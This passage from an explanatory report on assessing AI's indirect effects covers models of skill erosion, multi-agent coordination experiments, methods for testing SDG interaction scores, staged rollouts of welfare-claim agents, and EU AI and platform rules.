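*The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) presents a larger model of a firm with junior and senior staff. It also assumes that 5% of seniors retire each year, and that juniors become senior only by practicing, without AI, on work that AI cannot yet do well. In the main scenario, the firm has too few seniors from 2032. The loss of output is only 1.5% in 2035 but reaches 9% by 2050.

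The firm could instead give juniors a fifth of the difficult work to do unaided. It would then lose about 4% of output in 2035 and 5% in 2050. Without this remedy, it would lose less at first but more later. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's output would probably not choose the remedy.

### When averages are not enough

An agent-based simulation represents each person or firm separately and gives each one rules of behavior. "Agent" here means any simulated individual, not only an AI agent.

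*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who work either alone or with AI. In the model, working alone builds people's skill and using AI erodes it. People tend to copy those who earn more, and AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI, because their output becomes alike. A simplified version tracks only averages and measures the benefit of AI on a scale where a fully skilled person's unaided work is worth 1. A population that uses little AI continues to do so until the benefit reaches about 0.93, and then most people switch to AI. They switch back only if the benefit falls to about 0.33. This dependence on the past is called hysteresis, and it means that a change may persist even after its cause is reversed.

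Lock-in is weaker when the simulation follows individuals than when it uses averages, because people who still work alone stay more skilled than the average person. But the population can also split into experts and people who depend on AI.

In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) found that two populations with the same AI use and the same average skill can end in opposite states, depending on who has the skill. A temporary period of cheap AI can also leave a population relying on it after the price rises again. Equations predicted these outcomes as accurately as the simulation of individuals did once they tracked average skill separately for AI users and non-users, along with the spread of skill among non-users. An assessor should therefore try adding a few more stocks to the equations before simulating every individual.

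Both models assume that AI-assisted work is equally good whoever does it. That is doubtful for work such as programming, where experts seem to get more out of AI and so would have a reason to maintain their skill.

Simulating individuals is worth the extra effort when their responses to one another could change the result. In Fofanah's *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026), AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points if AI costs 70% of a human wage, but by 9.2 points if it costs the full wage. Cheaper AI displaces fewer people in this model because it makes firms expand. The result depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, so it might not hold for a welfare office, which doesn't get more claims when its costs fall.

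A simulation without firms would miss this effect. *Is AI Widening the Wage Gap?* (2026) simulates workers but not firms or vacancies. In that simulation, an education subsidy narrows the wage gap only modestly and after several rounds. It is unclear whether this would hold if employers could respond.

### When everyone has their own agent

Researchers can directly observe how AI agents behave, whereas they have to invent the rules that simulated people follow. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when people who share a resource each have their own agent. They used up to five models in 77 scenarios and compared these groups of agents with a single coordinator agent that served everyone.

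The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, whose team members could message one another.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for software changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic calendar, with facts spread over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time, displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

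In a fourth setting, agents placed group orders and made group bookings, and one user had a special request. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as the teams did.

Part of the trouble was that agents left the work to others. In teams of four, 66% of Claude Sonnet 5's agents did something about the computing budget, but in teams of sixteen only 10% did. Delay was also a problem in the group orders, where the agent placing the order was nearly always sent the special request but received it before ordering only 47% to 67% of the time.

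Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed group orders with a rule that an agent must read its messages before ordering. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns succeeded, compared with 46% without the rule. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success across all scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. Separate agents therefore don't necessarily do worse, but someone has to design the rules for them.

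This matters for the invented country because claimants may soon have their own agents, all competing for the same appointments at the welfare office. The country's delegation variable does not distinguish between one shared agent and thousands of separate ones. But the experiments cover short tasks and provide little evidence about how people and institutions would adapt over ten years. Running 74 of the scenarios once in every arrangement also takes about 370 hours, so a government would find that worthwhile mainly if it were choosing between such arrangements.

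### Parameters nobody has measured

A model can match the past perfectly and still be wrong about the future. Suppose the ministry knows only that its number of experts fell from 100 to 68 in ten years. At least three explanations fit that decline.

| Leave each year | Qualify each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Long-run number if 5 a year qualify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
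| 3.8% | 0 | 82 | 68 | 31 | 132 |
| 5% | 1 | 82 | 68 | 37 | 100 |
| 7% | 2.65 | 81 | 68 | 45 | 71 |

The first ten years look almost the same in every row, but restoring full recruitment has very different effects. In the last row, the country would never return to 100 experts. With enough unmeasured parameters, a modeler can produce almost any curve, including one that fits all the data. The best remedy here is to count the people who leave separately from the people who qualify.

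If no such count exists, the assessor can at least check whether the data determine the parameter. The usual test, called profile likelihood, fixes the parameter at one value, adjusts all the others to best fit the data, and repeats this for many values. If the fit hardly changes from one value to the next, the data contain almost no information about that parameter.

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) applied this test to a model of how delegation erodes human ability. They first fitted the model to average mathematics scores from the OECD's school tests between 2003 and 2022. It fitted equally well with learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1, a thousandfold range. Data from 15 countries with different levels of internet use narrowed the range to between 0.008 and 0.038.

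Park and colleagues' main claim is that human ability collapses once AI reaches about 85% of expert performance, but the school data do not test it. They used the data to fit only the equation for how ability responds to delegation, with internet use standing in for delegation. The threshold also depends on a second equation, for how delegation grows as AI improves. The threshold stayed between 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the parameters, but every run used the same equations, so it could still disappear if those equations are wrong.

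Catrinescu handles the problem well by labeling which parameters come from data and which are assumptions. The firm has lost half its seniors by 2051 in the main scenario, by 2034 if its AI learns a great deal from them, and never in some scenarios. Because this timing depends on two rates "we cannot observe", the paper's main result is the order of decline, with junior jobs falling before senior ones. Catrinescu also acknowledges that the 2027 low point in junior jobs follows from the assumed adoption curve.

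An assessor can do the same by changing each assumption in turn and noting which changes would alter the decision. In the example with 100 experts and recruitment restored in year 10, the number of experts falls to 66 if 4% leave each year, 57 if 5% leave and 50 if 6% leave. Oversight never runs short at the 4% rate. The ministry should therefore check its personnel records before relying on any of these figures.

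## Testing the scores against data and other methods

An assessor can look up how many experts a ministry has, but not whether −2 is the right score for AI delegation's effect on skill. Such a score can be tested in three ways. The scoring is reliable if a second panel, working separately, gives the same score. The score agrees with another method if, for example, official statistics also link more delegation to less skill. It has predictive accuracy if delegation later rises and does reduce skill. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others. European doctors agreed for centuries that bloodletting cured fevers, so their judgment passed the first test even though it was wrong.

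Researchers who check SDG scores against statistics mostly use correlations, which establish less than they seem to.

### What a correlation can establish

A typical study takes yearly figures for two indicators and reverses the sign of any that ought to fall, such as pollution, so that a rise always means progress. It then calculates Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the years from lowest to highest on each indicator and compares the rankings. If no years tie, the formula is

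ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of years and *d* is the difference between a year's two ranks. The result is +1 if the rankings are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Researchers commonly call a result above 0.5 a synergy, one below −0.5 a trade-off, and anything in between no link. Many also require a *p*-value below 0.05, meaning that unrelated indicators would produce so strong a correlation less than 5% of the time.

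The table gives five years of invented figures for the example country.

| Year | Cases decided by agents | Change | Average score on a skill test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | | 80 | |
| 2 | 12% | +2 | 77 | −3 |
| 3 | 16% | +4 | 74 | −3 |
| 4 | 18% | +2 | 73 | −1 |
| 5 | 22% | +4 | 72 | −1 |

Delegation rose every year and skill fell every year, so Σ*d*² is 40 and the rank correlation is −1. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders of five years are perfect matches or perfect opposites, so the *p*-value is 0.017, which is significant by the usual rules. But skill fell no faster in the years when delegation rose by 4 points than in the years when it rose by 2, and the correlation between the yearly changes is 0. Anything else that rose every year, such as the average age of the staff, would have the same rank correlation with skill.

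The correlation also doesn't show whether using more agents reduced skill or falling skill led offices to use more agents, because it would be −1 in either case. A cross-impact matrix scores these two effects in separate cells, and one correlation can't provide both scores.

Real statistics contain many such coincidences. *The Economy–Environment Nexus* (2022), a study of 95 indicators for Austria between 2009 and 2019, found a synergy between organic farming and people's ability to keep their homes warm, and a trade-off between the gender gap among early school leavers and the carbon emissions of new cars. Neither relationship has a plausible mechanism.

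### Experts and data in Austria

The Austrian study then compared correlations with expert judgment. Eight experts, including the study's two authors, assessed how 23 economic and environmental indicators affect one another. They settled most disagreements by majority and the rest in a workshop. There were enough data to compare the two methods for 185 pairs of indicators.

| | Synergy | Trade-off | No link |
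|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 25% | 4% | 71% |
| Correlations | 15% | 18% | 67% |
| Both methods | 11% | 2% | about 53% |

The methods agreed on about two-thirds of the pairs, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because both found no link for most pairs. If each method's answers had been assigned at random in the same proportions, the two would still have agreed on about 52% of the pairs (0.71 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.04 × 0.18). Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.3. The data confirmed 43% of the synergies that experts saw and half of the trade-offs, though experts saw only eight trade-offs.

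The reasons for disagreement are more useful than the percentages. All the experts thought that organic farming reduces the risk from pesticides, but in Austria the two rose together. Both can be true if organic farms used fewer pesticides while other farms used more. The experts also expected recycling to cut greenhouse gas emissions, but the official indicator counts only emissions produced within the country, so it would miss any savings in factories abroad. Economic growth may take years to raise nitrate levels in groundwater, but the study could only test delays of up to two years.

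Some mismatches came from how the experts used the scale. They marked a few pairs as "no link" because the effect depended too much on circumstances, which is different from expecting no effect.

*The Economy–Environment Nexus* concludes that links found by both methods are probably real. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the data add little if both indicators simply followed a trend. For example, the experts judged that renewable energy harms farmland birds, mentioning wind turbines, and the data showed a matching correlation. But the study also links the birds' numbers to ammonia from farms and to spreading settlements, and either could produce the same correlation even if wind turbines did no harm.

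### The Philippines and the European review

For *Sustainable Development Goal Target Interactions in the Philippines* (2022), Bongolan, Soria and Rivera invited people with at least five years of relevant experience to score pairs of SDG targets on the seven-point scale. The 169 targets form 14,196 pairs if direction is ignored, and the experts scored 1,256 of them. Only one person scored each pair, so the study could not measure whether scorers agreed.

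For comparison, the researchers took correlations from an earlier study of United Nations data. These correlations may not describe the Philippines alone. Using cut-offs of 0.6 and −0.6, they found 292 synergies and 236 trade-offs, and left every other pair unclassified, including pairs with no data.

Bongolan and colleagues compare expert judgments with data for targets that belong to the same goal, though they give no overall rate of agreement. Experts found 12 conflicts between these targets and the data showed 23, with none in common. Seven synergies appeared in both lists. One of the conflicts in the data is between reducing road deaths and providing health care for everyone. Economic growth probably explains this conflict better than any effect of clinics on traffic, since people buy more cars and governments build more clinics as incomes rise.

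A broader study by the European Commission's research service, *Uncovering SDG Interlinkages* (Fronza, Barbero Vignola and colleagues, 2023), collected 18,780 links from 92 publications and compared those based on expert judgment with those based on data. Water had the most synergies under both methods, and both showed a trade-off between farm productivity and the efficient use of water. The results differed for other goals. Climate action was among the three goals with the most synergies in the expert judgments, while industry ranked second in the data.

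This comparison cannot give a rate of agreement either, because the experts and the statisticians studied different places and often different pairs. Water may also rank high because of what researchers chose to study, since 11 of the 92 publications were specifically about water.

Agreement between methods is most convincing when the methods are independent. Experts who have read the statistical studies will tend to reproduce those studies' results, so an assessor should ask panelists which data they already know. Dawes's three SDG matrices were similarly less independent than they looked, because their contributors overlapped.

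### What the large reviews found

*Recurring patterns of SDG interlinkages* (Bennich, Persson and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 51 articles and found that synergies generally outweigh trade-offs. Fronza and colleagues found the same, but they suspect that researchers look for synergies more often, and some methods are not designed to detect trade-offs. The balance between synergies and trade-offs also depends on the method.

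| Source of the links | Synergies for each trade-off |
|---|---|
| Experts in the Philippines | 27 |
| United Nations data in the Philippine study | 1.2 |
| Experts in Austria, 185 pairs | 6 |
| Austrian data, the same 185 pairs | 0.8 |
| European review, links between targets | 8 |
| European review, links between goals | 2.8 |

The Austrian rows are the fairest comparison because they cover the same pairs. They support the suspicion that panels overlook conflicts, although some of the extra trade-offs in the data are surely coincidences. The last two rows come from the same publications and differ mainly in how the reviewers grouped the links, so even a simple count of synergies depends on the method.

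Results also change with the place and the dataset. Fronza and colleagues cite an analysis in which using a different dataset for the same variable changed the links considerably. For an AI assessment, this means repeating any important calculation with a second indicator, such as measuring caseworkers' skill with a test as well as by years of experience.

There is little research in the areas where an assessor of AI would most need it. *Existing gaps in understanding Sustainable Development Goals interactions*, by Khot, Warchold and Pradhan, reviewed 272 articles. Of those that did not cover all 17 goals, 81 dealt with water and only 31 with peace, justice and strong institutions. Only 21 of the 272 used methods designed to trace causes through a system, and about 2% looked at effects that cross borders. China was the subject of 31 studies, compared with 18 for all low-income countries combined.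 Bennich and colleagues reviewed 51 articles, of which only 11 gave the direction of influence.

Bennich and colleagues also report that giving developing countries a greater voice in international institutions appears to conflict with other goals, which they consider unlikely. In the data that Bongolan and colleagues used, this target had 26 trade-offs, one fewer than the target with the most. More correlations would not explain this result. Researchers would have to find out who does what differently when developing countries gain votes, and Fronza and colleagues call for more research on the people and interests involved in carrying out the goals.

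### Whether any goal speeds up all the others

Governments with little money want to know which goal to pursue first. The reviewers name education, water and partnerships as goals that drive progress on other goals. *Beyond Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Accelerators* tests such claims more strictly, using yearly scores for 114 countries from 2000 to 2024.

It used year-to-year changes instead of levels, which removes most of the problem with shared trends. For each country and each pair of goals, it estimated

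Δ*yₜ* = *a* + *b*₁Δ*yₜ*₋₁ + *b*₂Δ*yₜ*₋₂ + *c*₁Δ*xₜ*₋₁ + *c*₂Δ*xₜ*₋₂ + error

Here Δ*y* is the yearly change in one goal's score and Δ*x* the change in another's. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are both zero, knowing the past changes in *x* does not help to predict *y*. If either is not zero, *x* is said to Granger-cause *y*, after the economist Clive Granger. A third variable that affects *x* first and *y* later would produce the same result, so the test does not prove that *x* causes *y*, but it does give each link a direction.

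Seventeen goals form 17 × 16 = 272 ordered pairs. If no goal affected any other, about 272 × 0.05 = 13.6 pairs would still pass a 5% threshold, so a diagram of the results would show about 14 links that do not exist. In the Austrian study's full set of 4,301 pairs, about 215 would pass by chance.

The usual remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

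*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ (*k* / 272) × 0.05

where *k* is its place in the order. Every link up to that place counts. In this study 84 links passed, so the effective threshold was about 0.015 instead of 0.05, and on average no more than about four of the 84 should be false.

Forty of the links were synergies and 44 were trade-offs. No goal came close to speeding up all the others. Reducing inequality had the most outgoing links, but it reached only 8 of the other 16 goals, and some of those effects were negative. For example, progress on inequality tended to precede slower progress on poverty.

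The ranking of goals changed with the time lag as well as with the centrality measure. When the analysis used one year of past changes instead of two, about half of the links disappeared, and the new ranking had a correlation of 0.03 with the old one. Education had more outgoing than incoming links, but once the links were weighted by strength, the chance that it was a net driver was 54%.

Effective institutions had the highest row sum in the Swedish expert matrix, yet peace and strong institutions was the clearest net receiver of influence in the 114 countries. The experts may still be right, because a good court system may support progress for decades without improving from one year to the next, and a test based on yearly changes would miss that. Oversight capacity in the invented country is also slow to change, so a short statistical study could easily make it look unimportant.

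Even the links that pass the test describe an average across countries and are a poor guide to any one of them. For the median link, only 54% of countries had an effect in the same direction as the label. A government that relied on a link's sign would be wrong about its own country almost half the time.

*Synergies, Trade-offs, and Structural Pathways* (Kottari and Sahni, 2026), a study of India, shows what can happen without these precautions. It correlated the level of each of 79 indicators in one year with the level of every other indicator in the next. It kept correlations with a *p*-value below 0.05 and, for each pair, normally only the stronger direction. This left 2,643 links, or 86% of all pairs. Chance would account for only about 300, so most of the excess probably comes from steady trends.

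In one result, better access to piped water is followed by worse health, with several correlations near −0.9. Kottari and Sahni suggest that new pipes may carry unsafe water. That can happen, but two series with opposite trends would also produce correlations this strong, even if neither affected the other. It would be a mistake to delay a water project because of this result.

### Whether the scored effects happen

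Scores that agree with past data may still fail to predict later changes. Another part of *Beyond Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Accelerators* comes closest to testing predictions. The researchers took 31 effects claimed in three published studies and checked whether a rise in the first indicator preceded the expected change in the second over five years.

| Result | Effects |
|---|---|
| Supported | 2 |
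| Suggestive, but too weak to survive the correction for many tests | 3 |
| Unsupported | 16 |
| Impossible to test | 10 |

The two supported effects were those of better sanitation and less poverty on child survival, and even these are uncertain. Sanitation in the following year predicted child survival better than sanitation in the same year did. Later sanitation cannot affect earlier survival, so the dates in the data may be imprecise. Child survival also predicted later falls in poverty, so that link runs both ways.

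Sixteen of the 21 testable effects failed, which is a poor result for the published claims, though some real effects may be too slow or too small to detect. The method also produces errors. It linked wider health coverage to later declines in child survival, a result few doctors would believe, and the statistical evidence for this was stronger than for any of the three suggestive effects. Perhaps coverage grew most in countries where child deaths were already rare and could not fall much further.

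The three studies did not test true forecasts, because they were published between 2021 and 2023, when most of the data already existed. A true test would compare scores that experts gave years ago with what happened next. The comparisons in Austria, the Philippines and the European review did not do this, so they don't show how often a score of −2 proves correct. The Swedish matrix dates from 2017, which is long enough ago to try such a test. The same test is possible for environmental impact assessments, since the predicted effects of a dam are on file before construction starts.

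### Why AI is harder to test

ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022, so annual statistics since then give four data points. Four points have 24 possible orders, so even a perfect rank correlation has a *p*-value of 2/24, or 8.3%, and cannot pass the usual 5% test. Monthly figures would give more points, but each would add less information because one month usually resembles the next.

Comparing countries helps researchers measure the effects of sanitation because countries built sewers at different times. But AI companies often release a new model in many countries on the same day. If every ministry adopts AI agents in the same year, researchers have no ministry without agents to use as a comparison, and anything else that changed that year could also explain the results.

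AI also changes, so evidence about a program that drafted letters in 2024 may be of little use in assessing agents that decide whole cases. An assessor should record which systems each piece of evidence concerns and give older evidence less weight.

Multiple testing is a problem even in a small matrix. The invented country has 20 ordered pairs, so a 5% threshold would produce one false link on average if no real links existed. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false link would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With three indicators for each variable, every pair would need nine tests, and the expected number of false links would rise to nine. The assessor should therefore choose the main indicator for each link before looking at the data.

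### Tests an assessor can use

**Blind rescoring** measures reliability and needs no data about AI. A second panel receives the same definitions and guiding question but not the first panel's scores or reasons. The panels' agreement then has to be compared with chance, as in Austria. The invented country's matrix has 9 positive scores, 6 negative ones and 5 zeros. A second panel that assigned the same mix of scores at random would match the sign of a score about 36% of the time. If it matched 14 of the 20, or 70%, agreement would be just over halfway between chance and perfect.

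It is also worth asking the first panel to rescore a few links after some months. If the panelists cannot reproduce their own scores, there is little point in debating whether a link is −1 or −2.

**Staggered adoption** comes closest to testing whether the agents cause a change in skills. The ministry could choose 20 of 40 offices by lot to get agents now and introduce them in the other 20 two years later. Suppose that, before the late offices get agents, the average skill score falls from 80 to 74 in the early offices and from 80 to 78 in the late ones. A before-and-after comparison of the early offices would attribute the whole six-point drop to the agents. But the late offices lost two points without agents, which suggests that the early offices would have lost two anyway, so the estimated effect of the agents is a four-point drop.

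Drawing lots matters because the offices that volunteer first may have better managers or worse backlogs. If drawing lots is impossible, the assessor can compare regions or firms that adopted at different times for unrelated reasons, such as the date an old software contract expired, and check that their skill scores were moving in parallel before adoption.

The comparison fails if the agents also affect offices that do not have them, as the letter-writing tool affected freelancers who never used it. If young people stop training as caseworkers because they expect agents to take over everywhere, skill will fall in both groups of offices, and the difference between them will understate the agents' effect. Comparing whole regions would capture more of this effect than comparing offices, but it would still miss a nationwide loss of interest in the profession.

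**Dated forecasts** test whether the experts can predict a single link. A score of −2 must be restated as a forecast that could prove false, such as "In December 2028, caseworkers in the early offices will catch at least 5 percentage points fewer planted errors than those in the late offices." Forecasting the difference between the offices is better than forecasting the national average, which could fall for other reasons.

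Each expert gives the probability that a statement will come true. The assessor later calculates the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if the statement comes true, 0 if it does not). An expert who said 80% would score 0.04 if the statement came true and 0.64 if it did not. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25 every time, so an expert needs an average below 0.25 to show any skill. One forecast is almost no evidence of skill, because an 80% forecast should fail one time in five, so the panel should make forecasts for many links. Some of these should be links it scored 0, so that it can find out which effects it missed.

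Forecasting each link separately takes longer than forecasting only the final result, but a forecast of the final result can be right for the wrong reasons. If a panel predicts that AI will weaken oversight, and oversight weakens because parliament cut the auditors' budget, the panel will seem to have been right about AI.

The ministry will not have the money to test all 20 links, but within weeks it can partly test the highest-priority one, the effect of skill on oversight. It could give 60 auditors the same files with planted errors and let 30 of them, chosen at random, consult experienced caseworkers. If both groups found the same number of errors, the link's score of +2 would be hard to defend. Replacing it with 0 would change delegation's total effect on oversight from −2.5 to −0.5.

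## Reporting the results and using them in decisions

By the time the invented country's government decides on its approval rule, the ministry may have tested a few links, but most of the scores will still be judgments. The minister will probably read only one page of the assessment, so that page has to show how much of the result rests on evidence.

Suppose the page ranks the things the government should protect: skill (7 points), oversight (5.5), worker bargaining power (5) and competition among AI providers (3). The arithmetic is correct, but the ranking assumes that the three disputed influences on delegation slow it down. If they speed it up instead, competition ties for second place and oversight comes last. Without that information, the page is misleading, because a minister would reasonably conclude that competition can wait. The page also doesn't show that nobody scored the speed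 or cost of services.

A sound page would answer the government's question in words:

> Dropping the rule would probably make individual decisions easier to audit. It may still weaken oversight overall, because fewer people would know what a good decision looks like. This depends mainly on two untested judgments: that agents reduce caseworkers' skill, and that auditors need skilled people around them to find errors. We did not assess the speed or cost of services.

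The assessor should support this with a table showing when the calculated effect on oversight changes sign. In the illustrative table below, the score for skill's effect on oversight varies across the columns, and the weight on indirect effects varies down the rows.

| Weight | Score +2 (the panel's) | Score +1 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| ¼ | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.25 |
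| ⅛ | +0.13 | +0.38 | +0.63 |

The effect is negative in every column with a weight of ½, but with a weight of ¼ its sign depends on the score for skill. The ministry can test that score but not the weight, which is a convention, so the assessment supports no claim stronger than "may weaken".

### What belongs in the full report

The full report should begin by stating its assumptions about the place, the period, the level of AI use and the alternative to the policy. The research institute IISD similarly asks analysts to state their assumptions about interventions and to discuss the policy implications in more detail.

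The report also needs the whole matrix, with the definition of each variable and the question the experts answered. Twenty scores fit on half a page, and a larger matrix can go in a spreadsheet. Anyone who disagrees with a score can then change it and rerun the calculation. The report should also show dissenting scores beside the agreed ones and state what kind of expert gave them, because a disagreement between suppliers and caseworkers means something different from a disagreement within each group.

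For each link that a conclusion depends on, readers should be able to find the evidence, its date and the AI system it concerns. Official reports do not always make this possible. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators of online services, publishes an annual overview of the risks from large platforms. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found that the first overview did not make clear which sources supported which claims.

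Finally, the assessor should list which conclusions still hold when the scores are changed and which do not. *Setting a shared development agenda*, a study of SDG priorities in the Dominican Republic, describes another common check, which is to rank the same options by several methods and calculate how closely the rankings agree. This can show that a result depends on the formula, but it can't detect a wrong score if every method uses the same scores.

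### What officials want from a method

Researchers surveyed and interviewed Swedish decision-makers, as well as people who develop methods for analyzing how the Sustainable Development Goals interact. These methods ranged from self-assessment and expert judgment to statistics and computer models. The decision-makers wanted methods that were simple and flexible, with results they could understand and act on directly. They cared less about whether the results were accurate, precise, complete or quantitative. In interviews, they thought the methods broadly matched their priorities but were hard to use and produced results that were hard to act on. The developers knew little about what decision-makers wanted.

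A model cannot improve a decision if officials never use it, which is a good argument for simple scoring. A panel can score a small matrix in an afternoon. Researchers who scored SDG targets in Finland warned of "paralysis by analysis", which is also a risk for a subject as broad as AI.

But the study measured what officials prefer, not whether their decisions turned out well. Officials are much better at judging whether a method is usable than whether its answer is right. If the panel is wrong about skill, the mistake may not become obvious for ten years, when the officials who relied on it will probably have changed jobs. A ranking is the easiest result to act on, but also the least reliable. It therefore makes sense to keep the scoring simple and use the time saved to check the two or three links that could change the decision.

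### From a finding to a decision

*Governing Trade-Offs and Building Coherence in Policy-Making for the 2030 Agenda* (Nilsson and Weitz, 2019) describes a framework whose first stage is understanding how policies interact. The later stages are bringing that understanding into policymaking and assessing proposed decisions before they are made. The last stage requires the government to compare actual options, but the matrix contains only links between variables.

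In workshops that tested SEI's prototype Agenda 2030 Compass, participants identified which SDGs a proposed measure would affect, scored each effect from −3 to +3, and then used the prototype to calculate how the effects would spread to the other goals. In the invented country, a panel could compare three options in the same way: keeping the rule, dropping it, and dropping it while reserving some cases for people. The calculation would not settle the choice, because whether faster payments are worth somewhat weaker oversight is a political question that people who answer to voters should decide.

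One possible response to the finding is to research a single link further. This is worthwhile if a plausible result would change the decision and would arrive in time. The experiment with 60 auditors meets both conditions because it takes weeks and concerns the link that may determine whether the effect is positive or negative. Another survey of experts' general views on AI would not meet them.

The government could also commit to acting when a chosen indicator crosses a threshold. The threshold has to allow for delays, so in the earlier example it would be about 73 experts rather than the 60 needed for oversight. It also has to allow for chance. Suppose the ministry plants 50 errors each quarter and will stop expanding the use of agents if caseworkers catch fewer than 40. Caseworkers who catch 85% of errors on average would still fall short in about 12% of quarters. Waiting for two bad quarters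 in a row would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 1.4% in any given pair, but would delay the response to a real decline by three months. Whichever rule the ministry chooses, it should name the official who has to act.

A staged rollout limits the damage if the panel is wrong. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend tests that gradually increase exposure to possible harm and combine several kinds of evidence. In a first stage, agents could approve welfare claims alone but pass every proposed rejection to a caseworker. Honest claimants would get their money sooner, and staff would keep practicing on difficult cases. Auditors would need to check a sample of the approvals, because people are unlikely to report payments they received by mistake. Staging is less useful for detecting slow effects, which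 take longer to appear than most governments will wait. A successful first year would be good evidence that the software works, but it would tell governments almost nothing about how skilled caseworkers will be in year ten.

The most expensive response is to keep enough staff to take over if the agents fail. Suppose 100 caseworkers once decided every claim, and agents now decide half. The ministry could manage with 50 caseworkers, but to limit each person's extra work after a switch-off to 25%, it would have to employ 80. It would then reduce its staff by 20% instead of 50%. A cheaper version would keep only enough staff to handle urgent claims and let other claims wait, as long as parliament had agreed beforehand which claims were urgent.

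For the invented country, a staged rollout with a fallback for urgent claims seems the best of these options, because the scores are too uncertain to justify a permanent ban or an irreversible change. A government with a collapsing welfare office might reasonably accept more risk.

### Choosing the assessors and rescoring

AI developers know best what their systems can do, but they profit if the assessment is favorable. A government that has already promised savings has a similar interest. Excluding both would lose valuable knowledge and make the result easier for them to ignore. The Stockholm Environment Institute considers it a strength of scoring together that it gives stakeholders a sense of ownership.

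A reasonable compromise is for an independent body, such as the national audit office, to choose the variables and the panel. Suppliers and ministries could submit evidence and give their own scores, which the report would show separately. Independence matters most in the choice of variables, because a ministry that controlled the list could leave out everything it expected to go badly.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a similar division of responsibility inside companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI). The code separates risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. In the welfare ministry, the head of the claims service could own the risk, another team could track the indicators, its leadership could oversee both, and outside auditors could provide assurance.

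Outside auditors can be useful even when the company they assess is paying them. According to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), Pornhub refused to introduce site-wide age checks, arguing that they would drive people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the company non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. The refusal lasted two years, which also shows that audits have limited effect without enforcement.

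Scores for AI go out of date, so the panel should update them at least once a year, and also when a new model can do work that the old one could not, when the main supplier changes or when an indicator crosses its threshold. If only the agents have changed, the panel can rescore just the delegation row and column, which contain 8 of the 20 scores and take each panelist about 16 minutes. It should also rescore a few links that the change has not affected, without seeing the old scores. If those scores also change, the panelists are probably using the scale differently.

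### What the rules require

An assessor in the European Union (EU) has to deal with the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online services, and the AI Act, which covers AI models and systems. The table shows the status of both laws and two voluntary documents in early December 2026.

| Rules | Who assesses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, systemic risks | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | In force, and extends to ChatGPT by January 2027 |
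| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| Code of practice under the AI Act | Developers who sign it | Voluntary, available since July 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and some users of AI in sensitive areas | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
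| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organization that wants to | Voluntary international guidance, published in 2025 |

The DSA goes furthest in covering indirect effects. It requires companies to assess actual and foreseeable harm from their services to fundamental rights, public debate, elections, public health and children, among other things. The EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on August 31, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that OpenAI should therefore assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects the visibility of news publishers, because the law names media pluralism as a concern. This assessment would cover at least the start of a cascade in which publishers lose readers, then income, then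 reporters.

It is less clear whether the law covers conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. In *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, Mast (2026) considers the designation defensible but expects its consequences to depend on how the EU applies it. In any case, the DSA does not list wages, skills or market concentration among the risks OpenAI must assess.

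The AI Act defines systemic risk more narrowly. Hacker and colleagues explain that the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread through products built on those models. They object that older or smaller models can also do widespread harm. In the invented country, agents running on an ordinary model could erode caseworkers' skills just as much, and that loss would probably fall outside the definition.

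Developers who follow the code of practice must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks to fundamental rights and society. The code treats effects that compound or are hard to reverse as signs that a risk is systemic, so a developer could assess a cascade under it, but Hacker and colleagues expect most attention to go to the four named risks.

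Sources disagree about what signing the code achieves. Hacker and colleagues write that developers who follow it are presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, states that only official European standards can provide that presumption. The text of the Act supports the second view, and the Commission has not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

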